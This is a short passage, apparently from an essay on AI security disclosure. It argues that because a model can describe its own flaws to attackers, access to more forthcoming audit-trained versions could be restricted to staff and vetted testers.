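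Keeping the report private may not be enough, because a model, unlike ordinary software, could describe its flaws to any attacker who asks. Controlling who can question a model matters more as its descriptions become more accurate. Training a model to reveal secrets, as Li and colleagues did, is useful in an audit but could be harmful in a public chatbot. A developer could limit the more forthcoming version to its own staff and outside testers who have agreed to report privately.
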